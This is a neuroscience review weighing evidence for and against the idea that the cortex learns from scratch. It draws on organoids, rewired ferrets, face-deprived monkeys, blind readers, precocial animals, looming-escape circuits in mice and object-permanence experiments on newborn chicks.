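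Brain organoids avoid this difficulty. They are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from human stem cells, and they have no eyes, ears or body. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Neuroscience*, van der Molen and colleagues found that neurons in organoids fired in repeated sequences. They found similar sequences in slices of the touch-processing cortex from very young mice, but not in cultures where separated cortical neurons had reconnected. They concluded that such sequences reflect an architecture that forms during development and do not arise from experience.

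Separated neurons grown in culture also connect and fire, but they don't produce the sequences. Activity alone is therefore not enough to produce them, and the way the tissue grows must contribute. This is good evidence that the early cortex is more organised than a random network of neurons.

The organoid experiment is weaker evidence for innate knowledge, because it did not test whether the sequences correspond to anything outside the organoid or would help an animal to act. UC Santa Cruz's announcement, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), describes the sequences as instructions for understanding the world, but an organoid has no sensory contact with the world. The organoids were also active throughout, so that activity could have changed their connections.

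Byrnes compares Buzsáki's stock of meaningless patterns to the lottery ticket hypothesis in machine learning. Under that hypothesis, a large network with random weights contains, by luck, smaller networks well suited to a task, which training then finds and improves. On this view, early sequences are compatible with learning from scratch because they become useful only when experience selects some of them. The organoid results indicate that the stock of patterns depends partly on how the tissue develops, so it may not be entirely random.

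### Jan's objections to local randomness

Jan's point that neighbouring cells tend to carry similar signals is convincing for cats and ferrets, whose neighbouring neurons prefer similar angles. It is less convincing for mice, where a random choice between two adjacent neurons can be between quite different preferred angles. But mouse neurons still form an orderly map of positions in the visual field, so the signals of adjacent neurons are not completely unrelated. Byrnes didn't answer this objection directly.

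Jan also argued that the connections from layer 4 to layer 2/3 aren't random. They contact particular parts of the receiving neuron's branches, and synapses close together on a branch tend to be active at the same time, even while the branches are still developing. Jan acknowledged that Byrnes could attribute this order to learning. Yu and colleagues found that connections from layer 4 to layer 2/3 favour sister neurons as soon as researchers can detect these connections in any number, which strengthens Jan's case. Ko and colleagues found that connections between neighbours in layer 2/3 show no preference for similar tuning at first, which supports Byrnes. The two groups studied different connections, so both findings can be right.

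Jan's own examples suggest that retinal waves help to produce the tuning seen in animals reared with their eyelids shut, so Byrnes's question about the waves is a strong reply on this point. Genes may still produce some of the tuning.

Byrnes's argument from granule cells can apply only to areas that have them, and Byrnes says that many areas of the neocortex do, but not all. Jan noted that the motor cortex doesn't fit the argument. An argument that the whole cortex learns from scratch therefore needs another reason to include the remaining areas, such as Byrnes's view that every area runs much the same algorithm.

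### The four versions at the scale of synapses

*No useful output at birth.* The evidence about synapses is compatible with this version in mice, because excitatory neurons in their cortex have hardly any connections with one another in the first days of life. But mice are born at an early stage of development, and by the time their eyes open, the visual cortex produces organised responses that could be useful. Counting synapses cannot show whether any newborn uses its cortex to behave adaptively, because that is a question about behaviour.

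One version of the hypothesis is that cortical circuits produce no useful output until neural activity has shaped them. The known effects of altering retinal waves favour this version for orientation tuning. Layers, pathways and synapses can form in mice without neurotransmitter release, but those experiments did not test whether the resulting circuits could do anything. A mammalian equivalent of the zebrafish experiment would block all firing in the visual cortex and its inputs until the eyes opened, then record how neurons responded as the block wore off. Immediate tuning would refute this version, while tuning that emerged only gradually would strongly support it.

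The first wiring of the cortex is not strictly random, because neurons favour particular cell types, and in some cases sister neurons, when they form their first synapses. The evidence fits a weaker claim much better, that early local connections are largely random with respect to what neurons respond to. This holds for neighbouring layer 2/3 neurons in the mouse when the eyes open, and for the inputs layer 4 receives from within the cortex before the two eyes' signals match. It does not hold fully for the input from the thalamus. Nobody has shown whether it holds across the whole human cortex, since most of these measurements come from one area in mice.

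None of these experiments contradicts the version of the hypothesis that says there are no innate concepts. The most specific content researchers have found before visual experience is a preference for edges at certain angles, close to the senses and in a region whose inputs are predictable from the genes. Even there, which neuron prefers which angle seems to depend at least partly on activity. If the brain needs spontaneous activity to assign something as simple as an edge, it is hard to see how genes could specify in advance the individual neurons that will later represent a descendant or a broken promise.

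## Does experience decide what each area of the cortex comes to do?

Researchers have measured the early wiring of only a few areas of the cortex. Byrnes extends the hypothesis to the rest by arguing from cortical uniformity, his view that every area runs much the same learning algorithm. Adult areas do very different jobs. The back of the cortex handles vision, a strip across the top controls movement, and damage to Broca's area, towards the front on the left, leaves people struggling to speak. Byrnes reasons that if one algorithm does all of this, each area must have learned its job.

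### One algorithm for every area

The neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed the idea in 1978, and it became widely known through Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence*, which *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes at length. In Hawkins's account, Mountcastle saw the same layers, cell types and connections throughout the neocortex, with differences so slight that trained anatomists disagree about them. He concluded that every area performs the same basic operation and that an area becomes visual or motor because of what it connects to. He thought genes specified those connections. Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out that Mountcastle wrote only of a similar "processing" function, and that "algorithm" is Hawkins's word. Byrnes's argument needs the stronger claim that areas share an algorithm, because they could process signals in the same way without learning in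 the same way.

In *"Learning from scratch" in the brain*, Byrnes concedes that areas differ in the thickness of their layers, the shapes of their neurons and even the number of layers, which ranges from three to more than six. He treats these as differences in settings and large-scale wiring, and notes that the three-layered cortex shades gradually into the six-layered kind. An engineer can shrink part of a neural network bit by bit and still have a working learner at every step, but no such series of useful programs connects two unrelated ones, such as one that sorts lists and one that solves logic puzzles. The gradual shading supports the idea that the areas are related, but it is weaker evidence that they share one algorithm, because the embryo lays out the cortex with gradients of signalling molecules, which would produce gradual anatomical change in any case.

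Neuroscientists haven't settled whether the cortex repeats a single circuit. Douglas and Martin (2007), in *Mapping the Matrix*, trace the hypothesis back to the anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal and add that, a century after him, researchers know very little about the details of cortical circuits. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014), in *The atoms of neural computation*, found no consensus that such a circuit exists. Even Hawkins accepts that areas vary and says the issue is how much they have in common.

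Byrnes says he can't see how a uniform cortex would work if it did not learn from scratch. As support, he cites the transformer, the design behind current language models, which engineers can train to produce text, images, music or commands for a robot. One learning algorithm can therefore do many jobs if it receives different data.

Even if the whole cortex runs one algorithm, genes could in principle give each area its own useful starting connections, just as two copies of the same network do different jobs from the start if they are loaded with different weights. Byrnes can answer that random local wiring prevents this, but then the argument rests on the randomness, and uniformity adds little.

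Differences in settings raise a similar problem. If genes make activity last longer in one area than in another, that area may be better suited to holding a phone number in mind, though it still has to learn any number it holds. Byrnes allows this kind of bias. But if genes could set the preferred angle of every small patch in the visual cortex, those settings together would make a working edge detector. Settings can carry content if there are enough of them and they vary finely enough, so anatomical uniformity alone can't establish that an area starts out useless.

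*How uniform is the neocortex?* raises another possibility, that patches of cortex might contain several genetic programs and switch on the visual one when visual signals arrive, much as stem cells become skin or muscle depending on their surroundings. Experiments that change an area's input can show whether its job is fixed beforehand, but a change of job could come from either learning or this kind of switch. Jobs that no ancestor did, such as reading, are a better test, because evolution could not have produced a program for them.

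### Protomap and protocortex

Developmental biologists have also argued about how the borders between areas arise. In 1988 Pasko Rakic proposed that the radial glia, dividing cells in the embryonic brain, already carry a map of the future areas, which he called a protomap, and that their neurons migrate outward to the matching places. In 1989 Dennis O'Leary proposed instead that the cortex begins as a protocortex, a sheet that is much the same everywhere and acquires its areas from the fibres that arrive from the thalamus. Schlaggar and O'Leary (1991) supported this by transplanting embryonic visual cortex in rats into the area for touch. The transplants developed barrels, clusters of cells that each serve one whisker and that visual cortex normally lacks.

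Surveys of gene activity in single cells suggest that some differences between cortical areas are present early and others emerge later. *An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures* (Bhaduri et al., 2021) compared six areas of the human cortex during the second trimester of pregnancy. Many genes already differed in activity between areas in the radial glia, and the differences grew as these cells produced neurons. The front and back of the cortex had the most distinct patterns, and the areas between them became distinct later.

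Inputs still matter after that. Chou and colleagues (2013) studied mice whose visual cortex did not receive its usual fibres from the thalamus. The differences in gene activity that normally separate the primary visual area from its neighbours largely failed to appear.

So genes mark out rough territories and incoming fibres sharpen them. This requires very little change to Byrnes's view, which already allows genes to determine some wiring and settings. The atlases are evidence against the idea that cortical areas start out interchangeable. But we can't tell from the genes active in a neuron whether its connections would help the animal do anything.

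### Ferrets that see with auditory cortex

Mriganka Sur's group tested directly how much an area's input determines its function. Ferrets are born while fibres from their eyes are still growing into the brain. In newborn ferrets, the researchers removed some of these fibres' normal targets and cut the auditory input to the part of the thalamus that handles sound. Fibres from the eye then grew into this auditory thalamus, which still sent its signals to the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex therefore kept its genes, its position and its usual route from the thalamus, but received visual signals.

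Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex responded to light. In *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) found neurons that responded most strongly to edges at particular angles. These neurons were arranged in pinwheels, as in the visual cortex, but less neatly.

Von Melchner, Pallas and Sur (2000) tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. They rewired one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to go to one side for a reward after a sound and to the other after a light. They then presented lights that only the rewired hemisphere could detect. The ferrets went to the side they had learned for light, so they treated the signals as sight even though the signals had passed through auditory cortex. Their vision through this route was less sharp than normal.

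This is good evidence that the auditory cortex isn't limited to processing sound. It doesn't show that the cortex learned to see, because the visual signals could have switched on a stored program. Learning seems the simpler explanation, since the retina sends patterned activity from which a general algorithm could develop edge detectors. The untidy maps and blurred vision suggest that the auditory cortex is not perfectly suited to processing visual signals. The auditory and visual cortex are both early sensory regions with similar layers, so the result is weaker evidence about the areas involved in planning or social judgement.

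### Monkeys that had never seen a face

Face areas are among the strongest candidates for innate content. In people and monkeys, small regions on the underside and side of the cortex respond much more to faces than to other objects, and they lie in nearly the same place in every individual. Faces matter to any social primate, so natural selection could have favored an innate face detector.

Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques without letting them see faces. Staff wore welders' masks whenever they fed or played with the animals, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, though the infants could still hear and smell them. The infants had toys, moving furry surrogates and several play sessions a day. The team compared the infants' brains with those of four normally reared monkeys, using functional magnetic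 resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood supply as a sign of neural activity.

By 200 days of age, the normally reared monkeys had four or five regions that preferred faces to objects, in the same places from one scan to the next. The masked-staff monkeys had weak, shifting responses or none. Their cortex was otherwise well organised, with regions for bodies and scenes in the usual places, a normal map of the visual field, and regions for hands that were if anything larger than usual. The most important moving things they saw were probably hands, both their own and the gloved hands of the staff.

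The team discusses the possibility that an innate face area was present at first and withered without use. But normally reared monkeys show no face areas at birth either. *Development of the macaque face-patch system* reports that the same group scanned four infants, two of them from 10 days to more than two years of age, and the areas emerged only over the first five or six months. An innate area that is missing at birth and never appears without exposure to faces would be hard to tell from a learned one. According to the review *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, later exposure did not fully repair the deficit, which suggests a sensitive period.

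The group proposes that looking habits decide where the areas form. At birth, the visual cortex already has a map of the visual field that extends into these regions. If a young monkey keeps looking straight at faces, the faces repeatedly activate the parts of the map that serve the centre of gaze, and those parts become specialised for faces. Scenes fill the edges of vision and so shape other parts. Normally reared monkeys looked at faces long before they had face areas. When the deprived monkeys were first shown pictures containing both faces and hands, at 90 days or later, they looked more at the hands.

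Arcaro and colleagues conclude that even the interest in faces is learned, but other researchers disagree. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that still preferred faces after several months without seeing any, and treats this as a sign of a hard-wired mechanism. Arcaro and colleagues reply that the preference in those animals was not statistically significant. The dispute does not affect the finding that the face areas were absent, because an innate tendency to look at faces could come from below the cortex and give the cortex material to learn from.

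### Faces without sight

Findings from people born blind seem at first to contradict those from the monkeys. In *Visual experience is not necessary for the development of face-selectivity*, Ratan Murty, Teng and colleagues (2020) scanned 15 people who reported being blind since birth while they felt 3D-printed faces, hands, chairs and mazes. A rotating ring brought the objects within reach inside the scanner (MIT News, *Face-specific brain area responds to faces even in people born blind*). When sighted people felt the objects, faces produced more activity than the other objects at the site of the fusiform face area, the best-known human face region, perhaps because the participants pictured what they touched. The blind participants' response to faces was in the same place and about as strong.

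The team tested three explanations for the area's consistent position. The first is that the area depends on looking, and so needs input from the centre of gaze, which people born blind have never had. The second is that the area responds more to curved shapes, but in blind participants it responded no more to spheres and eggs than to cubes. The third is that the area's connections determine its position. The researchers measured how closely activity in the area rose and fell with activity elsewhere in the brain, and trained a computer model to predict from this pattern where face responses would be. A model trained on sighted people worked for blind people, and vice versa. Links with the frontal and parietal lobes seemed to matter most.

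Earlier work fits this. *Development of visual category selectivity in ventral visual cortex* (2017) found that the visual cortex of 14 people born blind distinguished between sounds related to faces, bodies, scenes and objects. Training can produce a similar response to unfamiliar signals. In *Face shape processing via visual-to-auditory sensory substitution* (2022), Arbel, Heimler and Amedi taught adults born blind to recognise faces through a device that turns pictures into sound. Their fusiform cortex then responded more strongly to the trained faces than to other things they heard through the device.

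The blind participants did have experience of faces, however. They were adults who had spent decades hearing other people speak and laugh, and they could touch their own faces. The monkeys raised by masked staff had little chance to learn about faces except by touching their own. The two results are compatible if the area needs experience of faces, but not necessarily visual experience. They still count against the looking explanation as a full account of where human face areas form. The evidence about connections is also less direct than it seems, because the researchers measured connections in adults, and these may partly result from what each region has learned.

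Results from artificial networks make face-selective responses harder to interpret. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, trained an image classifier after removing every picture that contained a face. Units that preferred faces emerged anyway, though they were less specialised than usual. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* finds such units even in untrained networks with random weights. If chance alone can produce some neurons that prefer faces, finding them in a young brain would not prove that genes contain a description of a face. The finding would still be hard to reconcile with Byrnes's definition if the rest of the brain could use these neurons without first learning which ones they were.

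### How early do the areas appear?

Human infants have face responses early. *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants* obtained usable scans from nine infants aged three to eight months as they watched films. In eight of them, regions that responded more strongly to faces or to scenes lay in roughly the adult arrangement. Arcaro and colleagues objected that the supposed face regions responded just as much to objects as to faces. In response, Kosakowski and colleagues (2022) scanned more infants and reported responses selective for faces, bodies and scenes in the matching regions. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) pooled two sets of scans, for a total of 65 infants, the youngest 2.6 months old.

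*Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months* analysed scans of 101 infants at two months and 44 at nine months, who viewed pictures from 12 categories such as familiar animals and household objects. Brain responses already separated the categories at two months. *The emergence of visual category representations in infants' brains* used electrical recordings from the scalp and found face responses only after four months. The two methods measure different things, so the ages need not agree.

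These ages are surprisingly young if people learn as slowly as monkeys appear to, since a monkey's vision generally matures several times faster than a human's. This is some evidence that humans have a stronger head start. But an infant of two and a half months has seen faces close up for most of its waking life. Only scans in the first days of life, or scans of infants who had never seen a face, could distinguish a head start from fast learning, and it would be unethical to keep infants from seeing faces.

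Scene areas offer a partial test of whether experience decides what a cortical area does, because infants see rooms long before they can move around them. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* found scene responses in infants two to nine months old, before they had any experience navigating on their own. So practice at navigating doesn't create the scene network, though seeing places still could.

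### An area for reading

Writing is only a few thousand years old, and until recently few people could read, so evolution can't have built an area for it. Literate adults nevertheless have one, the visual word form area. Its content must be learned, yet it develops in much the same part of the left hemisphere whatever script a person reads.

Saygin, Osher and colleagues (2016), in *Connectivity precedes function in the development of the visual word form area*, scanned children at five, before they could read, and again at eight. The region that would become the visual word form area did not respond more strongly to words than to other images at five, but it did at eight. Each child's pattern of connections at five predicted where the area would be.

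Five-year-olds know a lot of language, which might already have shaped those connections. Li, Osher and colleagues (2020), in *Innate connectivity patterns drive the development of the visual word form area*, therefore studied babies scanned within a week of birth. Activity in the future reading area was already more closely linked to activity in the future language regions than activity in neighbouring visual regions was, including regions that also serve the centre of gaze. Linked activity is only an indirect sign of physical wiring, and newborns have already heard speech in the womb, but they have not read anything. This is the clearest case of an area's connections being in place before its content.

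Blindness changes what such an area does. In people born blind who read Braille, the region also becomes active as they work out the grammar of spoken sentences, which does not happen in sighted readers. It seems to take on more language processing because it has language connections and receives no competing input about visual shapes.

### Does the cortex really reorganise?

Tamar Makin and John Krakauer dispute much of the usual evidence for a flexible cortex. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), they argue that after amputation, stroke or blindness, cortex strengthens abilities it already had rather than taking on new functions.

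Makin and Krakauer's criticism starts with how researchers draw maps. A map of the hand typically assigns each spot of cortex to the finger that drives it most. If a person loses that finger, the map reassigns the spot to the finger with the next strongest input. A neighbouring finger then appears to have taken over new cortex, though it may have had a weak connection there all along. Makin and Krakauer extend the point to early life, arguing that inherited structure limits what a piece of cortex can come to do at any age.

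*How uniform is the neocortex?* lists, as evidence for uniformity, blind people who use visual cortex to read Braille or to echolocate, and a man who lost his left hemisphere at five and later graduated from college. Makin and Krakauer argue that the visual cortex already received some input from touch and hearing, and that the right hemisphere already had some capacity for language. If they are right, neither case shows that any part of the cortex could learn any job.

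The rewired ferrets are harder to explain for people who think an inherited blueprint decides what each area does, because surgery gave the ferrets' auditory cortex visual signals it would hardly receive otherwise. They can cite the animals' blurred vision and disorderly maps as signs that experience can change an area only so far. Reading is also difficult for a strict version of their view, although they can say that a region suited to recognising detailed shapes only had to apply that ability to letters. Georgetown University's *A Brain Fingerprint* (2024) reports that in people born blind, the primary visual cortex develops a pattern of connections that differs from person to person. If an inherited blueprint decided the area's role, there should be less individual variation when sight is missing.

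Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new function. Byrnes can accept nearly all of Makin and Krakauer's criticism, since a region can have fixed inputs and a limited range of possible functions and still have learned the one it performs. He has to reject the claim that the inherited structure performs that function before any learning, but their reinterpretation of injury in adults doesn't establish that claim.

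### Predictable places, learned contents

The findings fit best with a cortex in which genes and early connections largely decide where a kind of content will form, while experience supplies the content. The reading area is very hard to explain any other way. The monkeys with normal hand areas but no face areas support the claim about experience, and the position of the face area in blind people supports the claim about genes and early connections. Innate content remains possible for faces in humans, because nobody has done the deprivation experiment on them and infants show early responses to faces. That would be a large exception, but it would not show that the reading area or the scene areas also started with content.

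Cortical uniformity is a useful simplification, but it isn't enough on its own to support Byrnes's conclusion. Areas differ genetically before they receive input from the senses, and not every area could do every job. The stronger evidence for learning from scratch is that, in some cases, an area's content changed when its input or experience changed.

Whether genes can attach a feeling to a concept also partly depends on whether the concept has a predictable place in the cortex. Turner argued that the functional areas of people born blind differ too much for a fixed detector to find a concept such as "person". But their face area, at least, is where it would be in a sighted person. That makes it more plausible that genes link a whole region to reward, the possibility that led Turner to raise his estimate in 2024.

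The loophole may partly extend to social life. The infants aged three to eight months also had face-preferring responses in the medial prefrontal cortex, which in adults is involved in thinking about other people. If concepts about people reliably end up there, a gene-specified connection to that region could influence how much someone cares about other people. But that connection could not distinguish a friend from a rival, or a kept promise from a broken one.

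## How can some animals walk, see and flee soon after birth?

A foal usually stands within about an hour of birth and can keep up with its mother within a day. Calves are nearly as quick, and chicks walk, peck and follow a hen soon after they hatch. These animals seem to have had no time to learn, so they look like counterexamples to the claim that the cortex starts out useless.

In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 2. “Learning from scratch” in the brain*, Byrnes asks whether any such behaviour is real or a misreading of an ambiguous movement, whether the animal learned it, perhaps before birth, and which part of the brain controls it. The behaviour counts against the hypothesis only if it is real and unlearned, and the cortex, striatum or cerebellum controls it. Foals undoubtedly stand soon after birth, so their case depends on the last two questions.

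### Early and late births

Biologists call foals, calves and chicks precocial because they can move about and sense well from the start. Species with helpless young, such as mice and cats, are altricial. Much of the difference comes from how long the young develop before birth. A mouse is born blind and hairless after about 19 days in the womb. A guinea pig, also a rodent, is born after about 68 days with fur, open eyes and working legs. The guinea pig's brain grows fastest before birth, while a rat's grows fastest afterwards.

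In *A unifying model for timing of walking onset in humans and other mammals*, Garwicz, Christensson and Psouni (2009) compared when 24 species start to walk, counting from conception. Adult brain size accounted for most of the variation. Counted this way, hoofed animals don't start unusually early for their brain size, nor do human infants start unusually late.

A foal that stands an hour after birth has had little time to learn outside the womb, but it spent about 11 months inside, where it moved its limbs and could learn from the results. This partly helps Byrnes's case that the cortex learns from scratch. However, a foal's cortex is much more mature at birth than a mouse's, so evidence from newborn mice can't show that a newborn foal's cortex contributes nothing.

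### Walking without a cortex

Walking depends on networks in the spinal cord called central pattern generators, which produce a rhythm without a rhythmic signal from the brain. In a common model, one group of neurons bends the leg, another straightens it, and each inhibits the other. When the active group tires, the other takes over and the leg swings back. Connections across the cord keep the left and right legs out of step. Cats can still step with their hind legs on a treadmill after surgeons cut the spinal cord. An area in the brainstem starts the rhythm, and stronger electrical stimulation there makes a cat go from walking to trotting to galloping.

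The spinal cord alone can't keep an animal upright or take it anywhere useful, so researchers have also tested animals that have lost only the cortex. Bjursten, Norrsell and Norrsell (1976), in *Behavioural repertory of cats without cerebral cortex from infancy*, removed the cortex from kittens and observed them as they grew up. The cats ate, drank and groomed themselves, and females mated and cared for their young. They used sight and touch to get around, and two of them learned to tell visual patterns apart in a maze.

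Rats without a cortex have clearer limits, which Byrnes describes in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence* (2024). They get around reasonably well and can swim to a platform they can see and climb onto it. But they sometimes get stuck in narrow passages, and they can't find a platform hidden just below the surface, which an intact rat locates from distant landmarks. Of these tasks, finding the hidden platform most needs a stored map of the surroundings, which is the sort of content Byrnes expects the cortex to learn.

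These animals show that walking, feeding and basic navigation don't require a cortex. An intact newborn's cortex may still contribute to these behaviors, since the rest of the brain may have compensated for its loss in these animals. The cats and rats also kept parts of the brain that Byrnes expects to learn from scratch, such as the cerebellum.

### Fleeing from a shadow

A dark disc that expands on a screen above a mouse makes it freeze or run for shelter, probably because it resembles a diving bird. *The neural circuits of innate fear*, a review, reports responses within 250 milliseconds, which leaves little time for elaborate processing. The retina sends signals directly to the superior colliculus, a visual centre in the brainstem. The colliculus connects directly to the periaqueductal gray, a nearby region that starts the escape (*Cognitive Control of Escape Behaviour*). *Tonically active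 GABAergic neurons in the dorsal periaqueductal gray control instinctive escape* (Stempel, Evans and colleagues, 2024) describes excitatory neurons there that determine both whether the mouse runs and how vigorously.

Every step in this route is in the Steering Subsystem, but the cortex can influence the response. *Genetic activation of ERK2 recapitulates core neurodevelopmental features of Rasopathy syndromes* lists visual, prefrontal and other cortical areas whose signals to the colliculus regulate escape. The review *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* reports that mice were less likely to stop moving in response to a flashing light when researchers silenced output neurons in the visual cortex. A cortex that had learned to adjust an innate circuit could have this effect.

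The response develops later than is often assumed. In *Development and experience-dependent modulation of the defensive behaviors of mice*, Narushima, Agetsuma and Nabekura (2022) tested mice that had never seen the disc. At 16 days, shortly after their eyes opened, 11 of 12 never fled, though some froze or startled. Mice fled on about 18% of trials at 21 days and 66% at 28 days.

Experience affected this change. Mice that spent their fourth week in darkness fled on 22% of trials, compared with 54% for mice in similar boxes with normal lighting. They froze more often instead, but ran just as fast when they did flee. The dark-reared mice fled more when tested again a week later, so seeing the disc at 28 days seemed to undo the effect.

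So mice can flee from a looming disc without having seen one before, but they seem to need visual experience for flight to become their usual response. We can't tell from the experiment whether the darkness affected the colliculus, the cortex or both. However, Albrecht, Ramirez and colleagues (2025), in *Developmental analysis of visually evoked defensive behavior identifies age and sex-specific responses*, found that escape peaked at about 30 days of age, while adults mostly froze.

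The amygdala poses a more serious problem for Byrnes. *Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway* traced a second route, from the colliculus through the thalamus to the lateral amygdala. Activating the first part of this route with light produced fear responses without any disc, and damage to the amygdala blocked the full range of responses to the disc. Byrnes expects the amygdala to learn from scratch, so if the response is innate and depends on the amygdala, he needs to explain what the amygdala contributes.

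One possibility is that the colliculus recognises the threat, while the amygdala supplies a general state of readiness that the brainstem circuit needs in order to act. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli*, found that separate groups of collicular neurons drive escape and freezing, so the colliculus does at least some of the sorting between the two responses. Another possibility is that the colliculus had trained the amygdala earlier in the mouse's life. In that case, the colliculus must be able to teach the response but not produce it alone, since mice with a damaged amygdala didn't respond. The experiment didn't test either explanation.

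*Corticostriatal control of defense behavior in mice induced by auditory looming cues* links a pathway from the cortex to the striatum with mice's defensive responses to approaching sounds. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An intralayer microcircuit in the temporal association cortex underlies sensory-induced escape*, point to another cortical area. But a mouse that has been able to hear for weeks has had many chances to learn that a sound gets louder as its source approaches. These results would count against the hypothesis only if mice that had never heard anything approach also responded, and needed the cortex to do so.

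### Practice inside the egg

In the 1930s, the psychologist Zing-Yang Kuo watched chick embryos through the membrane of opened eggs and proposed that pecking begins with the heartbeat. An early embryo's head rests on its chest, so each beat lifts and lowers it. Later the embryo actively bends its head when something touches it, and its beak begins to open and close as the head moves. Fluid then enters the throat and the embryo swallows. By hatching, it has combined nodding, opening the beak and swallowing many times. Lehrman used this work in 1953 to argue that a behaviour present at hatching could still have a history of development, which people overlook when they call it "innate".

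Kuo's account shows how practice could occur before birth, but it can't be the whole explanation. Songbird embryos also have beating hearts, yet their hatchlings gape for food instead of pecking. Later experiments on chick embryos found that the spinal cord generates leg movements without sensory signals from the legs, so embryos can start moving without outside stimulation.

In the 1950s Eckhard Hess tested whether chicks have to learn to aim their pecks by fitting them with goggles that shifted everything they saw to one side. The chicks pecked to that side of the grain. After several days their pecks landed closer together but still missed. Practice had evidently made them steadier, but the link between where they saw a grain and where they pecked was already set. This is good evidence that chicks' aim is innate, but it doesn't show that the forebrain has innate skills, because the optic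 tectum (the bird's equivalent of the superior colliculus) could be controlling the aim.

### Chicks that have seen one object

Researchers can control what a chick experiences much more strictly than they can for most newborn animals. As *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* notes, young monkeys, rats and pigeons need a parent, and seeing the parent could teach them about objects. Justin Wood's group at Indiana University hatches chicks in darkness and raises each one alone in a chamber where computers control what appears on the walls. Chicks are a fair test of Byrnes's claim about the cortex because he defines the cortex as the whole pallium, a part of the forebrain that birds also have. A bird's pallium has clusters of cells instead of layers, but its circuits are similar to those in mammals.

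*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) describes the main experiment, which used 35 chicks. For a week, each chick saw a single virtual object turning back and forth through 60 degrees, and imprinted on it. In the second week, the chick chose between this object, often shown from an angle it had never seen, and an unfamiliar one. The chicks spent more time with their own object across all 11 new ranges of viewpoint. They did so even when the new view of their object differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen than the unfamiliar object did.

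The chicks must have learned what their own object looked like, but it is unclear whether they also needed innate knowledge of objects to recognise it from new angles. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested this with vision transformers, artificial networks that divide a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. They lack the built-in spatial biases of convolutional networks.

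The researchers built a virtual copy of the chamber, moved a simulated chick around in it and recorded 80,000 images from its point of view. Without labels, the transformer learned to give similar internal descriptions to images seen within 300 milliseconds of each other and different descriptions to images further apart. Successive views of a turning object are close together in time, so the network gradually learned to treat them as the same thing. The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier to identify the object from the network's descriptions. Most versions of the network matched or exceeded the chicks' score.

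The comparison isn't entirely equal, because the classifier learned from labelled pictures of both objects, and the chicks had no labels. With a classifier that needed no labels, the system still did better than chance. The networks also received their images in a fixed order, whereas a chick chooses where to look.

By a rough estimate, a chick gets about 430,000 images on its first day, assuming its brain learns from a new image every tenth of a second and it sleeps half the time. This suggests that a day provides a lot of data for learning to see. In the 2024 experiments, networks that used time as a teaching signal also tended to succeed and fail at the same viewpoints as the chicks, which is better evidence of similar learning than a similar overall score.

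The chicks also need experience with surfaces to recognise objects. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* reports that chicks recognised objects with surfaces but not line drawings of the same objects. This is easier to explain if the chicks' ability comes from general learning than if they hatch with a stock of shapes.

Some of that learning could happen in the egg. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2026) trained transformers on simulated retinal waves, with settings based on recordings from chicks. Before training, no layer was sensitive to the angles of lines, and the networks grouped objects by colour. After training, early layers were sensitive to angle and later layers grouped objects by shape. This shows that the simulated waves contain enough structure to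 teach a general learner these things, though a chick's brain may not learn them that way.

### Objects that disappear

The case for innate content is stronger for object permanence, the expectation that an object still exists when it is out of sight. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence*, Wood, Ullman and colleagues (2024) raised eight chicks for four days with one moving object and nothing that could hide it. Two virtual screens then appeared, and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more time near that screen during the next minute. In a harder test, a screen covered the object and carried it to one side, and seven of the eight went to the right place.

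In a second experiment, four chicks lived in a world where the object always reappeared from behind the screen it had entered, and four others in a world where it always reappeared from behind the other screen. After seeing this thousands of times, all eight chicks still went to the screen the object had gone behind. The swap was perfectly predictable, so a flexible learner should have learned it. The groups were small, but every chick behaved the same way, and Byrnes thought the results were sound.

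Wood and colleagues suggest that the chicks learned from retinal waves before they hatched. A wave is a bounded patch of activity that moves along a continuous path, much as an object does. If the brain learned from the waves during a critical period that then closed, later evidence might not change what it had learned.

Byrnes prefers an explanation based on an innate rule in the optic tectum. The rule keeps a running estimate of whether each part of the visual field contains something worth approaching. New visual signals update the estimates, which also shift with visible movement. An estimate therefore stays near the place where the object disappeared, and it can move with a screen that slides aside with the object behind it. The chick doesn't need a concept of a hidden object, and thousands of swaps wouldn't change the rule, because it isn't a learning algorithm. Byrnes calls this a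 hunch, and he couldn't confirm that the tectum can shift its estimates in this way.

Wood and colleagues also report that chicks raised with objects that visibly jump from place to place develop impaired object permanence. Neither account explains this easily. A fixed rule shouldn't depend on what the chick sees, though Byrnes allows the tectum some adjustable settings. Visible jumps also shouldn't matter if learning had ended before hatching.

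A third explanation is that the chicks can learn from visible movement but not from hidden movement. The transformers in the 2023 experiments link only views within 300 milliseconds of each other. A chick that learned this way would notice a visible jump but might never connect an object's disappearance with its return several seconds later.

### What would refute the hypothesis

Wood's group recorded where the chicks stood, not their brain activity, so these experiments can't show which part of the brain is responsible for object permanence. Object permanence would be a strong candidate for an unlearned behaviour that needs the cortex if silencing a newly hatched chick's pallium removed it but blocking spontaneous activity throughout development did not.

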